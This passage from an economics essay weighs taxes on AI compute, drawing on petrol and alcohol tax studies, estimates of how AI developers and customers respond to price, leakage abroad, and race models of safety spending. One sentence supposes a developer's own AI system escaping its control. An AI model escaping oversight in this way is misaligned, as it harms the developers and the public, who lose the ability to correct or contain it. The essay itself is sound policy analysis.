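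A second case had a much better result. The United States introduced a more accurate laboratory test of fuel economy in 2008 but kept using the old one to enforce its rules. The old ratings were too favourable, and switching to the new ones changed a car's estimated lifetime fuel cost by $1,700 on average. Yet the old ratings explained over 97 percent of the variation in the new ones. A government can adjust the tax rate to correct an error that affects every payer in a similar way, but this can't correct for scatter, where payers with the same measurement do very different amounts of harm.

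For AI, this means that a tax on training compute would be only slightly less effective if the counting formula understated everyone's compute by the same proportion, but much less effective if developers with equal compute had very different safeguards. Nobody can run the regression for AI developers, because nobody observes their marginal harm. The method also treats the observable measure as fixed, whereas developers can choose their training compute. A tax that rose with the size of a training run would encourage them to shift compute to inference or smaller runs, and training compute would then explain less of the variation in harm than it did before the tax.

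### Petrol and local air pollution

Petrol taxes offer a good real-world test of Diamond's formula, because cars differ enormously in how much they pollute per gallon. *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2013) uses about 120 million observations from California's compulsory smog checks, which record each car's odometer reading and emissions. Comparing successive checks on the same car, usually two years apart, shows how its mileage changed as the price of petrol rose from about $1.35 to $3.20 a gallon between 1998 and 2008.

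The dirtiest quarter of cars emitted about ten times as much nitrogen oxide per mile as the cleanest quarter. Owners of the dirtiest cars also responded most to fuel prices. A 10 percent rise reduced their mileage by about 2.9 percent, compared with 1.5 percent on average for all cars, while owners of the cleanest cars did not cut back at all. Part of the reason is that dirty cars tend to be older and belong to poorer people. Some households also own two cars and use the newer one more when petrol becomes expensive. But much of the difference remained after accounting for age, income and second cars.

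This pattern favours a flat tax, as in the swapped version of the two-group example. It also raises the best rate. In 1998, the average pollution damage from a gallon of petrol was 61 cents, but it was 86 cents when weighted by price response, as Diamond's formula requires.

Even so, the flat tax performed poorly. The table shows how much of the loss from local pollution would have remained, on average over the period, under the best tax of each kind.

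| Petrol tax | Share of the loss remaining |
|---|---|
| One rate for the whole state | 70% |
| A rate for each county | 65% |
| A rate for each vehicle age | 34% |
| A rate for each age in each county | 27% |

The published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018), also found that the best flat tax removes less than a third of the loss. A small number of very dirty cars caused much of the damage. To discourage them even a little, the tax had to be too high for over 72 percent of vehicles, and it was still far too low for the dirtiest. With the dirtiest 1 percent of cars off the road, a flat tax would have removed 38 percent of the loss instead of 30 percent.

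Knittel and Sandler also derive a formula for the case in which the logarithm of harm follows a bell curve, so that most payers do modest harm and a few do a great deal. The best flat tax then removes a share *e*^(−σ²) of the loss, where σ² is the variance of the logarithm. In this case, a link between harm and price response changes the best tax rate but not the share of the loss removed. In their California data, σ² is about 1.47, so a car one standard deviation above the median does about 3.4 times the median car's damage per gallon. The best flat tax would remove 23 percent of the loss according to the formula, compared with 30 percent in their simulation.

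If one standard deviation among AI developers meant a factor of ten instead of 3.4, the share would drop to about 0.5 percent. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the factor of ten is a guess and a handful of companies will not follow a smooth curve. But the drop shows how quickly a flat tax loses its value as harm becomes more unequal, even without any unfavourable pattern in price responses.

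Varying the tax by vehicle age did far more good than varying it by county, because age is a much better sign of how dirty a car is. A government that wants to tax AI developers at several rates would need a similarly good sign of how dangerous each developer is. Several rates would not be worth the expense if that sign were as weak as a California driver's county is for predicting how dirty their car is.

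### Alcohol and heavy drinkers

A small group of drinkers accounts for most of the harm from alcohol. *Tax design in the alcohol market* (Griffith, O'Connell and Smith, 2018) cites American figures showing that frequent binge drinkers are 7 percent of the population but drink 45 percent of the alcohol that adults consume, and that binge drinking causes about three-quarters of the social cost of excessive alcohol use. Each additional drink also causes more harm than the one before it.

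The study covered 11,634 British households that recorded their shopping with hand-held scanners. It used purchases in 2010 to sort households by how much they drank and purchases in 2011 to estimate how they responded to prices. Heavy drinkers bought stronger and cheaper drinks than light drinkers did. When prices rose, they were more willing than light drinkers to switch drinks but less willing to give up alcohol. For a tax meant to make the heaviest drinkers drink less, this pattern is less favourable than the one Knittel and Sandler found for petrol.

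In Griffith and colleagues' version of Diamond's rule, the best single rate equals the average marginal harm plus a correction. The correction is positive if the people who do the most harm also respond most to the tax, and negative if they respond least. Griffith and colleagues then compare a single rate with a system that sets different rates for the alcohol in different drinks.

At the time of the study, Britain taxed beer and spirits by alcohol content but wine and cider by the litre. Replacing this with the best single rate on alcohol content would have been worth around £1.2 billion. Setting different rates for different drinks would have added about £400 million if the heaviest-drinking 18 percent of households caused 95 percent of the harm. The extra gain would be smaller if harm were less concentrated, and zero if every unit of alcohol did the same harm. These amounts depend on assumptions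 about how steeply harm rises with drinking, because shopping records don't cover accidents or violence. They also leave out drinks bought in pubs and restaurants.

By these estimates, choosing the right thing to tax was worth three times as much as varying the rate. Alcohol causes the harm directly, but a litre of drink may contain a lot of it or very little. Compute is more like the litre than the alcohol, because a FLOP may go into a model that helps with cyberattacks or into one that recommends films. A tax on compute therefore has the weakness that Griffith and colleagues wanted to remove from the British system.

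Their different rates work because heavy drinkers buy different drinks from other people. A high tax on strong spirits falls mainly on heavy drinkers, even though the rate doesn't depend on how much the buyer drinks. In a short summary of the research, Griffith and colleagues estimate that such rates could close about half the gap between Britain's existing system and an ideal one with a personal tax rate for every drinker. A minimum price for alcohol relies on the same habits. *Price Floors and Externality Correction*, by Griffith, O'Connell and Smith, found that one raised the price of the cheap drinks heavy consumers prefer and greatly reduced how much they bought. To copy this for AI, a government would have to find something that dangerous developers buy and harmless ones don't.

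### Do uniform corrective taxes suit uneven harms?

The law professor Victor Fleischer (2015) concluded from such cases, in *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, that a uniform tax is easy to design if one more unit causes the same harm whoever is responsible. Such a tax suits governments with limited information and few inspectors, because they don't need to know anything about the person paying. Carbon dioxide meets this condition, since a tonne warms the planet equally whatever its source. Fleischer thinks the attention paid to carbon has hidden how often the condition fails elsewhere. In his view, this failure explains why many food taxes would do little for public health and why most taxes on vices raise money without changing behaviour.

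He would reserve corrective taxes mainly for harms that vary little by source, as with global pollution, or that vary in ways officials can easily observe and sort into categories, as with congestion charges. A flat tax on compute does not meet the first condition if a few developers create most of the risk. Rates that differ between developers might meet the second, but training compute, the most obvious basis for them, is a poor indicator of which leading developer is most dangerous.

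Two other law professors, Masur and Posner, make the opposing case in *Toward a Pigouvian State*. They want American agencies to use Pigouvian taxes far more and argue that existing laws already allow this in many areas. Their central argument is that a regulator needs less information to set a tax than to order a specific remedy. Before ordering a factory to install a scrubber, which removes pollutants from smoke, a regulator has to know both what the scrubber would cost the factory and how much it would benefit the neighbours. To set a tax, the regulator needs to know only the harm the pollution does, because the factory then compares the tax with its own costs and decides what to do. Since regulators make mistakes, the instrument that requires less knowledge should do better.

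That argument is convincing when a regulator can charge each payer for its own harm, but much less convincing for a flat rate. The best flat rate depends on how each payer responds to price as well as on how much harm each causes. In the two-group example, a regulator who knew both harms exactly but ignored the price responses might choose the average, $5, which would make the loss two and a half times as large as with no tax. Masur and Posner's reasoning therefore supports different rates for different developers, where those are feasible, more than it supports a flat tax on compute.

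Masur and Posner accept that a regulator would still have to put a value on the harm, and that a petrol tax may be inefficient if the government already regulates cars adequately. Similarly, AI safety rules that lower a developer's marginal harm also lower the right tax on its compute, so a tax set without regard to those rules would be too high. Masur and Posner do not think these difficulties justify the usual practice of ordering companies to take particular measures.

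The regulation of car exhaust supports that practice. Taxing exhaust directly has not been technically feasible, so most countries limit how much new vehicles may emit per mile. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, reports that air pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by over 99 percent since the limits began in 1967. Better engines might have caused some of that fall without the limits. But a petrol tax that worked only by reducing mileage would have had to stop nearly all driving to cut pollution as much.

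### Harm that rises steeply

Diamond's formula requires each developer's marginal harm. In the two-group example, this harm is assumed to be constant, which is doubtful for AI because a larger model may have dangerous abilities that a smaller one lacks.

Suppose the frontier developer creates no risk until it uses 95 units of compute, when its model gains an ability that carries $1,000 of expected harm. Further units add no harm. At 100 units, its marginal harm is therefore zero, and the formula gives a tax of zero. Yet a flat rate slightly above $5 would bring the developer just below 95 units and prevent the whole $1,000 of harm. The tax would cost about $125 in lost computing, of which the small developers would bear $112.50, so in this example it is well worth having. A rate of $4 would cost $80 and prevent no harm, because the developer would still use 96 units.

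A government would have to know where the danger begins, which changes as algorithms improve. It could also prevent the harm at a much lower cost, $12.50, by acting on the frontier developer alone. The example still shows that a flat tax can be useful even when a developer responds weakly to price, since a small cut in compute at the right point could matter a great deal.

The best flat rate also changes when the frontier developer's marginal harm is very large. In the original example, with constant marginal harm, the small developers stop using compute once the flat rate passes about $11, so the most they can lose from a tax is the full value of their computing, about $556. When the frontier developer's marginal harm is $10, losing all of that value would far outweigh the benefit. But if its marginal harm is above roughly $35, the best flat rate jumps from about a tenth of that harm to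 the whole of it. At a marginal harm of $50, a flat tax of $5 removes 10 percent of the loss, while a flat tax of $50 removes 56 percent by driving every small developer out of business and halving the frontier developer's use.

Somebody who expects catastrophe could thus reasonably defend a flat tax even in the case where it looked worst, but only at a very high rate. A $50 charge on the frontier developer alone would also halve its use, without taxing the others. These results assume that use responds linearly to price, even at prices far outside the range anyone is likely to have observed. An earlier version of *Tax design in the alcohol market* similarly warns that, when harm is highly concentrated, shortcuts based on a few summary statistics indicate which way to change the taxes but not what the best rates are.

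### Developers who react to one another

The formula also assumes that a developer's compute use depends only on the price. But AI developers also respond to each other, since they compete for chips, customers and staff, and watch how quickly their rivals are moving. Diamond studied this kind of problem on roads, where people drive less when there is more traffic. He concluded that the price should be lower if the drivers who cause the most harm tend to ignore the price but avoid congestion.

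*Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of MIT teaching notes, gives an example with two drivers. One responds strongly to tolls. The other mainly dislikes traffic and does more than three times as much harm with each extra unit of driving. If a toll raises the price of driving from 1 to 1.1, the first driver cuts back from 0.25 units to about 0.21. The second then drives more because the road is emptier, going from 0.075 units to about 0.087. Near a toll of zero, the drop in harm from the first driver exactly offsets the rise in harm from the second, so the best toll is zero even though the drivers harm each other.

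The same thing could happen with compute. In the two-group example, a flat tax of $1 leads the small developers to give up nine units and the frontier developer to give up one. If the frontier developer then takes over more than one of those nine units, it uses more compute than before the tax. This might happen if chips are scarce and lower demand from others shortens waits or reduces prices, or if customers switch to it from small developers that have had to cut their services. If it took over two units, expected harm would rise from $1,000 to $1,010.

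Developers' reactions to one another's cuts can also make a flat tax work better. A frontier developer may buy so much compute largely because it fears that rivals will overtake it. If it gave up one more unit for every three that its rivals gave up, the same $1 tax would reduce its use by four units instead of one. The best flat rate, and perhaps even whether it should be above zero, then depends on whether developers are competing mainly for a limited supply of chips or for a lead over one another.

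## How do AI developers respond when compute costs more?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much frontier developers cut their training compute when its price rises. The price of compute has fallen for years, so economists have had few sudden increases to study. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and they disclose little about how much compute they use. The indirect evidence is consistent with anything from almost no response to a strong one.

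### Staff, data and the profit from a bigger model

Whitfill and Wu (2025) came closest to measuring this response in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, although they were studying whether a fixed stock of chips would hold back AI systems that do AI research. That depends on how easily developers can replace compute with researchers, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of compute rises by 1 percent relative to wages, compute per employee falls by σ percent.

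The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu's simpler model gives σ = 2.58, which means that a 10 percent rise in the price of compute would reduce compute per employee by about 22 percent. Their other model assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the developer's newest model. It gives σ = −0.10, which economic theory rules out but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a rise in the price of compute would not change compute per employee.

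The two models give different results because one uses the price of a FLOP and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more FLOP per employee, which suggests that they can easily substitute compute for labour. But AI models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, and companies still shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that substitution is difficult.

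Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending that year suggests that experiments and other research cost several times as much as the final training runs. Whitfill and Wu also say it isn't obvious which of their models is right.

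Even a reliable σ would not be the price elasticity, because a company can also reduce its research as a whole. For a company with constant returns to scale, a textbook formula combines the two effects:

elasticity = (1 − s)σ + sη

Here *s* is compute's share of research costs, and η measures how much research the company gives up when research becomes more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that hardware makes up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of a frontier model, which suggests that *s* is about 0.6. If η is 0.5 (an invented figure), the elasticity is 1.3 when σ is 2.58 and 0.3 when σ is zero. A 10 percent price rise would therefore cut compute by roughly 13 percent or 3 percent, depending on which of Whitfill and Wu's models is right.

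*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that chooses the size of its model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. A better model attracts more customers but costs more to train and run. How the company responds to the price of compute depends on what limits it.

In the version of the theory that Hao and Merrill start from, the best model size and the best amount of data for a developer limited by compute both grow roughly in line with the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Training compute is proportional to their product, so a 10 percent price rise would cut training compute by about 17 percent. A developer limited by data already trains on everything it has, so it would use as much compute as before and pay 10 percent more for it. The 17 percent is a rough guide because the theory gives upper bounds on growth,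 not exact predictions.

The imaginary company also has no rivals, while real developers are racing each other. Hao and Merrill found that actual spending on training is higher than the starting version of their theory can justify. Within the theory, that spending makes sense only if customers' willingness to pay hardly falls as AI models improve. Developers may instead be spending for reasons outside the theory, such as fear of being overtaken, in which case a levy that reduces their profits may have little effect on how much they train.

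### What a 10 percent levy would cost

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A 10 percent levy would cost the company nearly $1 billion a quarter if it bought the same amount of compute. If Anthropic didn't raise its budget to cover the levy, it would get about 9 percent less compute. But at fourfold growth a year, its compute spending rises by 10 percent every 25 days, so even then the levy would set it back by less than a month.

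A compute levy can be large relative to a developer's revenue. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, when its revenue was reportedly about $3.7 billion. A 10 percent levy on that spending would have cost $500 million, or nearly 14 percent of revenue. Applied only to the final training runs of released models, the levy would have cost about $50 million, or just over 1 percent of revenue. OpenAI was already spending more on this compute than it earned, so its response would have depended mainly on whether investors would cover the levy.

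The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that an AI tax probably can't both raise substantial revenue and do much to slow AI down. This conflict is mild at a low rate. On $10 billion of compute spending, a 10 percent levy raises about $980 million if the elasticity is 0.2 and about $800 million if it is 2, but it cuts compute by 2 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. The conflict is much sharper at rates high enough to stop most training. A government can't infer from high revenue that the levy is reducing risk.

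### Tariffs and export charges

Chip tariffs are the closest governments have come to a compute levy, but they are a poor test of how frontier developers respond to higher prices. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those imported for American data centres. The leading American developers train mostly in such data centres, so their later purchases are weak evidence of how they would respond to a charge they had to pay.

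The tariff did cover chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. The Trump administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there in return for 25 percent of the sales. Those sales needed an American licence, and the Chinese government could discourage companies from buying the chips. A fall in sales could therefore be due to the price or to either government's decisions.

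*How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers a much broader tariff. It projects that the cost of AI servers could rise by 50 to 75 percent, and that this would price about 1,000 smaller laboratories and start-ups, with annual budgets under $10 million, out of frontier compute entirely while the largest companies keep building. But a company with $10 million a year already can't afford a frontier training run, so the tariff would mainly affect its smaller models and experiments.

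### How customers respond to the price of AI services

The evidence on demand for inference is much better. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several hosting companies sell the same open-weight model at different prices, so the paper compares hosts of the same model on the same day, allowing for each host's usual popularity. A simple comparison of prices and sales across models would be misleading, because better models usually cost more and also attract more customers.

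Across 32,539 daily observations, Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 1.11, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. A host that raised its price by 10 percent would lose about 10 percent of its usage. Some of those customers would buy the same model from another host, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that the whole market responds substantially less. OpenRouter's software also chooses a host for many customers, partly on price, so the estimate does not wholly reflect customers' own decisions.

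A sale in 2026 produced larger changes in use. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, customers could buy two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, at discounts that soon reached 60 and 90 percent, respectively. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. Spending therefore more than doubled on Terra and rose by nearly 40 percent on Luna, so both elasticities were above 1. Use of Sol, which OpenAI launched the same day but did not discount, rose by only 11 percent.

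Much of this was also customers switching, since about three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. Use of the two models was even higher in the six days after the sale, but customers were still paying less than at launch because OpenAI had permanently cut its own prices by then. The higher use therefore doesn't show that they had stopped caring about price.

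*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, describes demand as inelastic overall. It found that businesses pay high prices for important tasks while hobbyists move to cheaper models. OpenRouter's customers are mainly software developers, many of them at start-ups, so these results may not apply to the wider market.

These results are also weak evidence about demand for training compute. When customers buy fewer tokens, the developer immediately runs less inference, but it has already paid for training. How much it spends on the next training run depends on what it expects to earn from a better model, how much money investors will provide, and what its rivals are doing. If OpenAI's customers switch to Anthropic because of a price rise, OpenAI may have less money for training and Anthropic may have more.

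Most customers also don't buy the most capable models. In December 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that about 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or lower on a combined benchmark index, while the best model scored over 0.7. A tax that discouraged translation or role-play on cheap models would reduce inference considerably without affecting the case for training a frontier model.

### Training less, or needing less training

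A Pigouvian tax on compute is meant to make developers train less. That reduces risk if a developer cuts the dangerous part of its training, but a company will cut whatever is least valuable to it. OpenAI's final training runs took only a tenth of its research and training compute in 2024, so it could have cut that compute 9 percent by running a tenth fewer experiments and still trained the same models that year. Running fewer experiments would probably have delayed later models and their risks, but some of the cancelled experiments might have been safety tests.

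Developers can also try to do the same work with less compute. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that better software helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. After a saving of that size, a 10 percent levy would still leave the cost 12 percent lower than before. OpenAI made this improvement without a levy, and says it still needs both more compute and more productive compute.

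Better training methods weaken a levy in the same way. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, ordinary progress offsets a 10 percent levy in about a month. The levy also gives developers a reason to speed up that progress. A model trained with fewer FLOP through better methods is just as capable and no less dangerous. Risk may rise if the methods spread to developers who could not previously afford the capability.

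A levy on training alone also encourages developers to use more inference instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can train a model to do a task reliably for $100 million, or train a weaker model for $10 million and spend an extra $1 per task on inference to let it reason for longer. The weaker model is cheaper for up to 90 million tasks. With a 10 percent levy on training, it is cheaper for up to 99 million.

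If developers shift compute from training to inference, the effect on risk depends on how often someone must use a capability to do harm. Higher costs per task would hinder a criminal who needs millions of attempts, but would hardly matter to a government, or to a developer whose own system has escaped its control, if a few thousand attempts are enough. A tax on chips would not encourage this shift because it applies whatever the chips are used for. Taxing only tokens would push developers towards more training.

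### Passing the cost on, or waiting

A developer that raises its prices to cover the levy can keep training as before. How much of the cost it passes on depends on its competitors. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that companies hosting Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models charged less than twice what they paid to rent the chips. Compute therefore made up more than half the price, so a 10 percent rise in rental costs would add 5 to 10 percent to the price if the hosts passed on the full increase.

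Demirer and colleagues found that prices changed in only 0.9 percent of usage-weighted weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5 percent for open ones. The developer of a closed model might therefore absorb a levy until it launches its next model. Even then, it can't raise prices freely, because open-weight models cost nearly 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models have put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

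By contrast, a tax on training might not raise prices at all in the short run, because it leaves the cost of running the model unchanged. Training costs the same however many tokens the developer sells. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts that cost at $1 million to $400 million, already spent by the time the model goes on sale, whereas the cost of running the model depends on chips, memory bandwidth and energy. Irwin and colleagues, who favour a tax on tokens, list pass-through among the questions that economists still need to model.

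A levy could also discourage customers from adapting models to their own needs. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a company sells inference and fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's data. When compute for fine-tuning is expensive, the company charges more for fine-tuning and customers train on less data. Training on less data makes the resulting products worse but doesn't change the underlying frontier model.

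If developers pass higher compute costs on to customers, the higher prices reduce risk when they deter people who would misuse a model, but can increase it if those people move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Higher prices do nothing about dangers that arise inside the developer before customers use a model.

Developers might instead postpone buying chips, particularly if they expect the tax to be temporary. Announcing the tax long in advance would have the opposite effect at first, because companies would hurry to buy before it began. A frontier developer that waited one quarter could lose much of a new model's time in the lead. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually keeps its position for only a few months, and that none of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had been on sale in February of that year.

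A delay only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to reduce it. For example, software companies could use a few more weeks to patch the flaws that the next model will be able to exploit.

### Moving abroad

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that an American compute tax would not slow AI development worldwide, because investment would go to other countries. It says AI companies are already looking abroad for data-centre sites as American politicians resist new construction. Brazil and Mexico are the newest hotspots, according to ITIF, and the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub. Faivre and Cen, who are more sympathetic to taxing AI, also warn that taxes on data centres' electricity or water could send computing offshore.

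ITIF's examples show that companies consider foreign sites when building at home becomes difficult. They don't show how much investment a tax of a given size would move abroad, and ITIF offers no estimate. Its claim that a tax would *only* redirect investment implies 100 percent leakage, meaning that all the investment lost at home would go abroad.

The shortage of chips supports that claim in one respect. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (GPUs are the graphics processors used for AI). If chipmakers already sell every chip they can make, any chips that American developers stop buying will go to others, and the world will use as many as before. But most of those other buyers don't build frontier models. A foreign cloud company can use the chips immediately, while a new rival to OpenAI or Anthropic would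 also need experienced researchers and billions of dollars. Frontier development would therefore shift to others less than chip use would.

A worldwide levy would work differently during the same shortage. If supply is fixed and every available chip sells for $30,000, a 10 percent levy would force the seller to lower its price to about $27,300 to sell them all, and buyers would still pay $30,000 including the levy. The chip maker would bear the whole levy, and nobody would use less compute, nor would risk fall, until factories cut their output or delayed expanding it.

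The need for electricity limits how quickly developers can move abroad. A large AI data centre needs as much electricity as a city, and a developer can't take its existing sites and grid connections with it. In the first few years, most leakage would come from developers building new data centres abroad. The incentive to do so could still be strong, since a 10 percent levy would cost Anthropic about $4 billion a year at its recent rate of spending.

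Export controls limit where developers can go. The United States has required licences for advanced chips sent to the United Arab Emirates since 2023. It could refuse a licence to a developer trying to avoid the levy, or grant one only if the developer paid. It has controlled exports to Brazil and Mexico much less tightly, so ITIF's argument is more convincing for those countries.

A government could also design the levy so that companies can't avoid it by moving their data centres. Irwin and colleagues would charge their token tax where the customer uses the model, regardless of where the data centre is. This covers inference but not training. Taxing American companies on their training anywhere in the world would cover both, but the tax office would have to check what chips in other countries had computed. Companies could also move the legal ownership of a model, which is much easier than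 moving the hardware. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by transferring intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries.

Leakage matters more if developers are less careful abroad. Suppose a levy reduces compute at home by 10 units and increases it abroad by 6. If every unit is equally dangerous, expected harm falls by as much as it would from a 4-unit cut with no leakage. If weaker supervision makes each foreign unit twice as dangerous, the 6 extra units abroad add as much expected harm as 12 units at home, so total expected harm rises.

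### Who would cut back most

Developers with small, fixed budgets would probably cut their compute by a larger percentage than frontier companies, but nobody has measured the difference.

| Developers | What researchers have measured | What one can infer about dearer compute |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | How compute per employee moved with prices at four companies, with contradictory results | A small cut compared with their normal growth, if investors keep paying |
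| Start-ups | No price response; CSIS projects that broad tariffs would price many out | A large cut, since they have little money in reserve |
| Universities | No price response | About 9 percent less compute after a 10 percent price rise, if grants stay fixed |
| Open-weight developers | How customers choose among companies that host the same model | Hard to recover the cost, because rival hosts can sell the model too |

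Open-weight developers differ widely. DeepSeek, one of the four companies Whitfill and Wu studied, competes near the frontier, while many others adapt existing models on a few rented chips. Chinese open-weight developers would pay nothing under an American levy on American data centres, and they would gain customers if the levy raised the prices of American models.

If the ranking in the table is right, a flat tax would mainly reduce compute use by developers who pose little danger, unless the frontier companies' cuts, though small in percentage terms, add up to more FLOP than those of start-ups and universities combined.

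## Does dearer compute make competing developers safer?

Diamond's formula for the best flat tax assumes that each unit of compute does a fixed amount of harm, so a tax can reduce risk only by reducing use. But developers also decide how careful to be. When compute becomes more expensive, a developer can cut the experiments that make its next model more capable or the work that makes the model safe, and its choice depends partly on its rivals. Economists have built several models of this choice since 2023. Their results differ on whether more expensive compute makes developers safer, and calculations with two of the models suggest that a modest tax would have little effect on safety in either direction.

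### Splitting compute between performance and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe developers who compete for a single prize. Each one buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance (*Xₚ*) and safety (*Xₛ*). Its performance is

p = B × Xₚ^β

and its safety is

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

*B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while β and α measure how quickly the results grow with compute. If β is 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance.

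The comparison depends mostly on θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer spends more on safety. θ could be close to zero, or even negative, if customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

A developer's chance of winning the prize equals its share of everyone's total performance. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss, *d*. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so if two developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, the chance that both avoid it is 81 percent. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

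When the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. To see why, multiply both kinds of compute by the same number, *c*. Performance changes by a factor of *c*^β, and safety by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the exponent is −0.5, and halving both kinds of compute multiplies *s* by about 1.41. The developer does less safety work, but its system becomes so much easier to control that it is safer overall. If θ is 0.5 instead, the exponent is 0.25, and halving both kinds of compute multiplies *s* by about 0.84. For two developers who each start at *s* = 9, the chance of disaster falls from 19 to 14 percent when θ is 2 and rises from 19 to 22 percent when θ is 0.5.

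Developers can respond to a levy by changing how they split their compute between the two kinds, so they wouldn't cut both equally. The table shows the chance of disaster for two identical developers, calculated from the model's equations with invented values: α and β are 0.5, each developer loses as much from a disaster as the prize is worth, and each starts with a 95 percent chance of avoiding one.

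| Rise in the price of compute | Chance of disaster if θ = 2 | Chance of disaster if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 10 percent | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| 100 percent | 8.7% | 10.9% |

Doubling the price of compute changes the danger by only about a percentage point. When θ is 2, a 10 percent price rise leads each developer to cut performance compute by about 7 percent and safety compute by about 10 percent. The less capable systems are easier to make safe, but the cut in safety compute cancels most of that benefit.

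Nobody knows θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment which found that helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly as the number of parameters grew. That might mean cheaper compute doesn't harm safety, but a chatbot's politeness is weak evidence of whether a developer could keep control of a much more capable system.

The model also treats compute as the only input, although developers need researchers and data too. It assumes that developers each make one decision, all at the same time, and know each other's costs and beliefs. No developer can enter or leave the race, so the model can't show what happens if a levy drives the weakest competitor out. Jensen and colleagues couldn't prove most of their claims because the equations were too complicated. Instead, they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every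 case they tried.

### Charging developers different prices

Jensen and colleagues also consider a government, or a cloud company, that can set a different compute price for each developer. If one developer's compute becomes cheap enough, the chance of disaster falls almost to zero. That developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and use its compute for safety.

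Unless θ is low, a small subsidy to one developer makes disaster more likely, because the developer uses some of the extra compute to race and its rivals are still close enough to respond. The benefit of a very large subsidy depends on the prize having a fixed value. If developers want more capable AI for its own sake, even a developer without serious rivals has a reason to keep pushing performance.

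When a government can afford only a moderate subsidy, the best recipient depends on how the developers differ. If one of two developers gets more performance from each unit of compute, and either could cause a disaster, the choice depends on θ. When θ is low, subsidising the weaker developer is better, because helping the stronger one would widen the gap and push the weaker one to neglect safety. When θ is high, subsidising the stronger developer is better, because it is under less pressure and can spend more on safety. At the highest values of θ, giving no subsidy is safer than subsidising either developer.

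In this model, subsidising the more careful developer can reduce safety. In one set of simulations, one developer knows how hard safety is and the other underestimates the difficulty. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the second developer is extremely overconfident, the subsidy should go to the realistic one. If the second is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising it instead can be safer.

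A similar result appears when one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than the other does. Helping this more worried developer leads the other to cut safety to keep up. Helping the less worried developer gives it a lead, which relieves some of the pressure, and the worried developer doesn't cut its own safety much in response. Helping the less worried developer produced less danger under many of the values that Jensen and colleagues tried.

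Most of these simulations halve the price for the favoured developer. Exempting one company from a 10 percent levy would be a much smaller subsidy, and small subsidies are the most likely to increase the danger unless θ is low. A government would also have to know each developer's productivity and beliefs to choose the right company.

### How much time a levy would buy

A levy might still reduce risk by slowing all developers down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

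A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. Going slower gives safety research more time to progress before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer with dangerous systems at each level, so delay doesn't always reduce risk.

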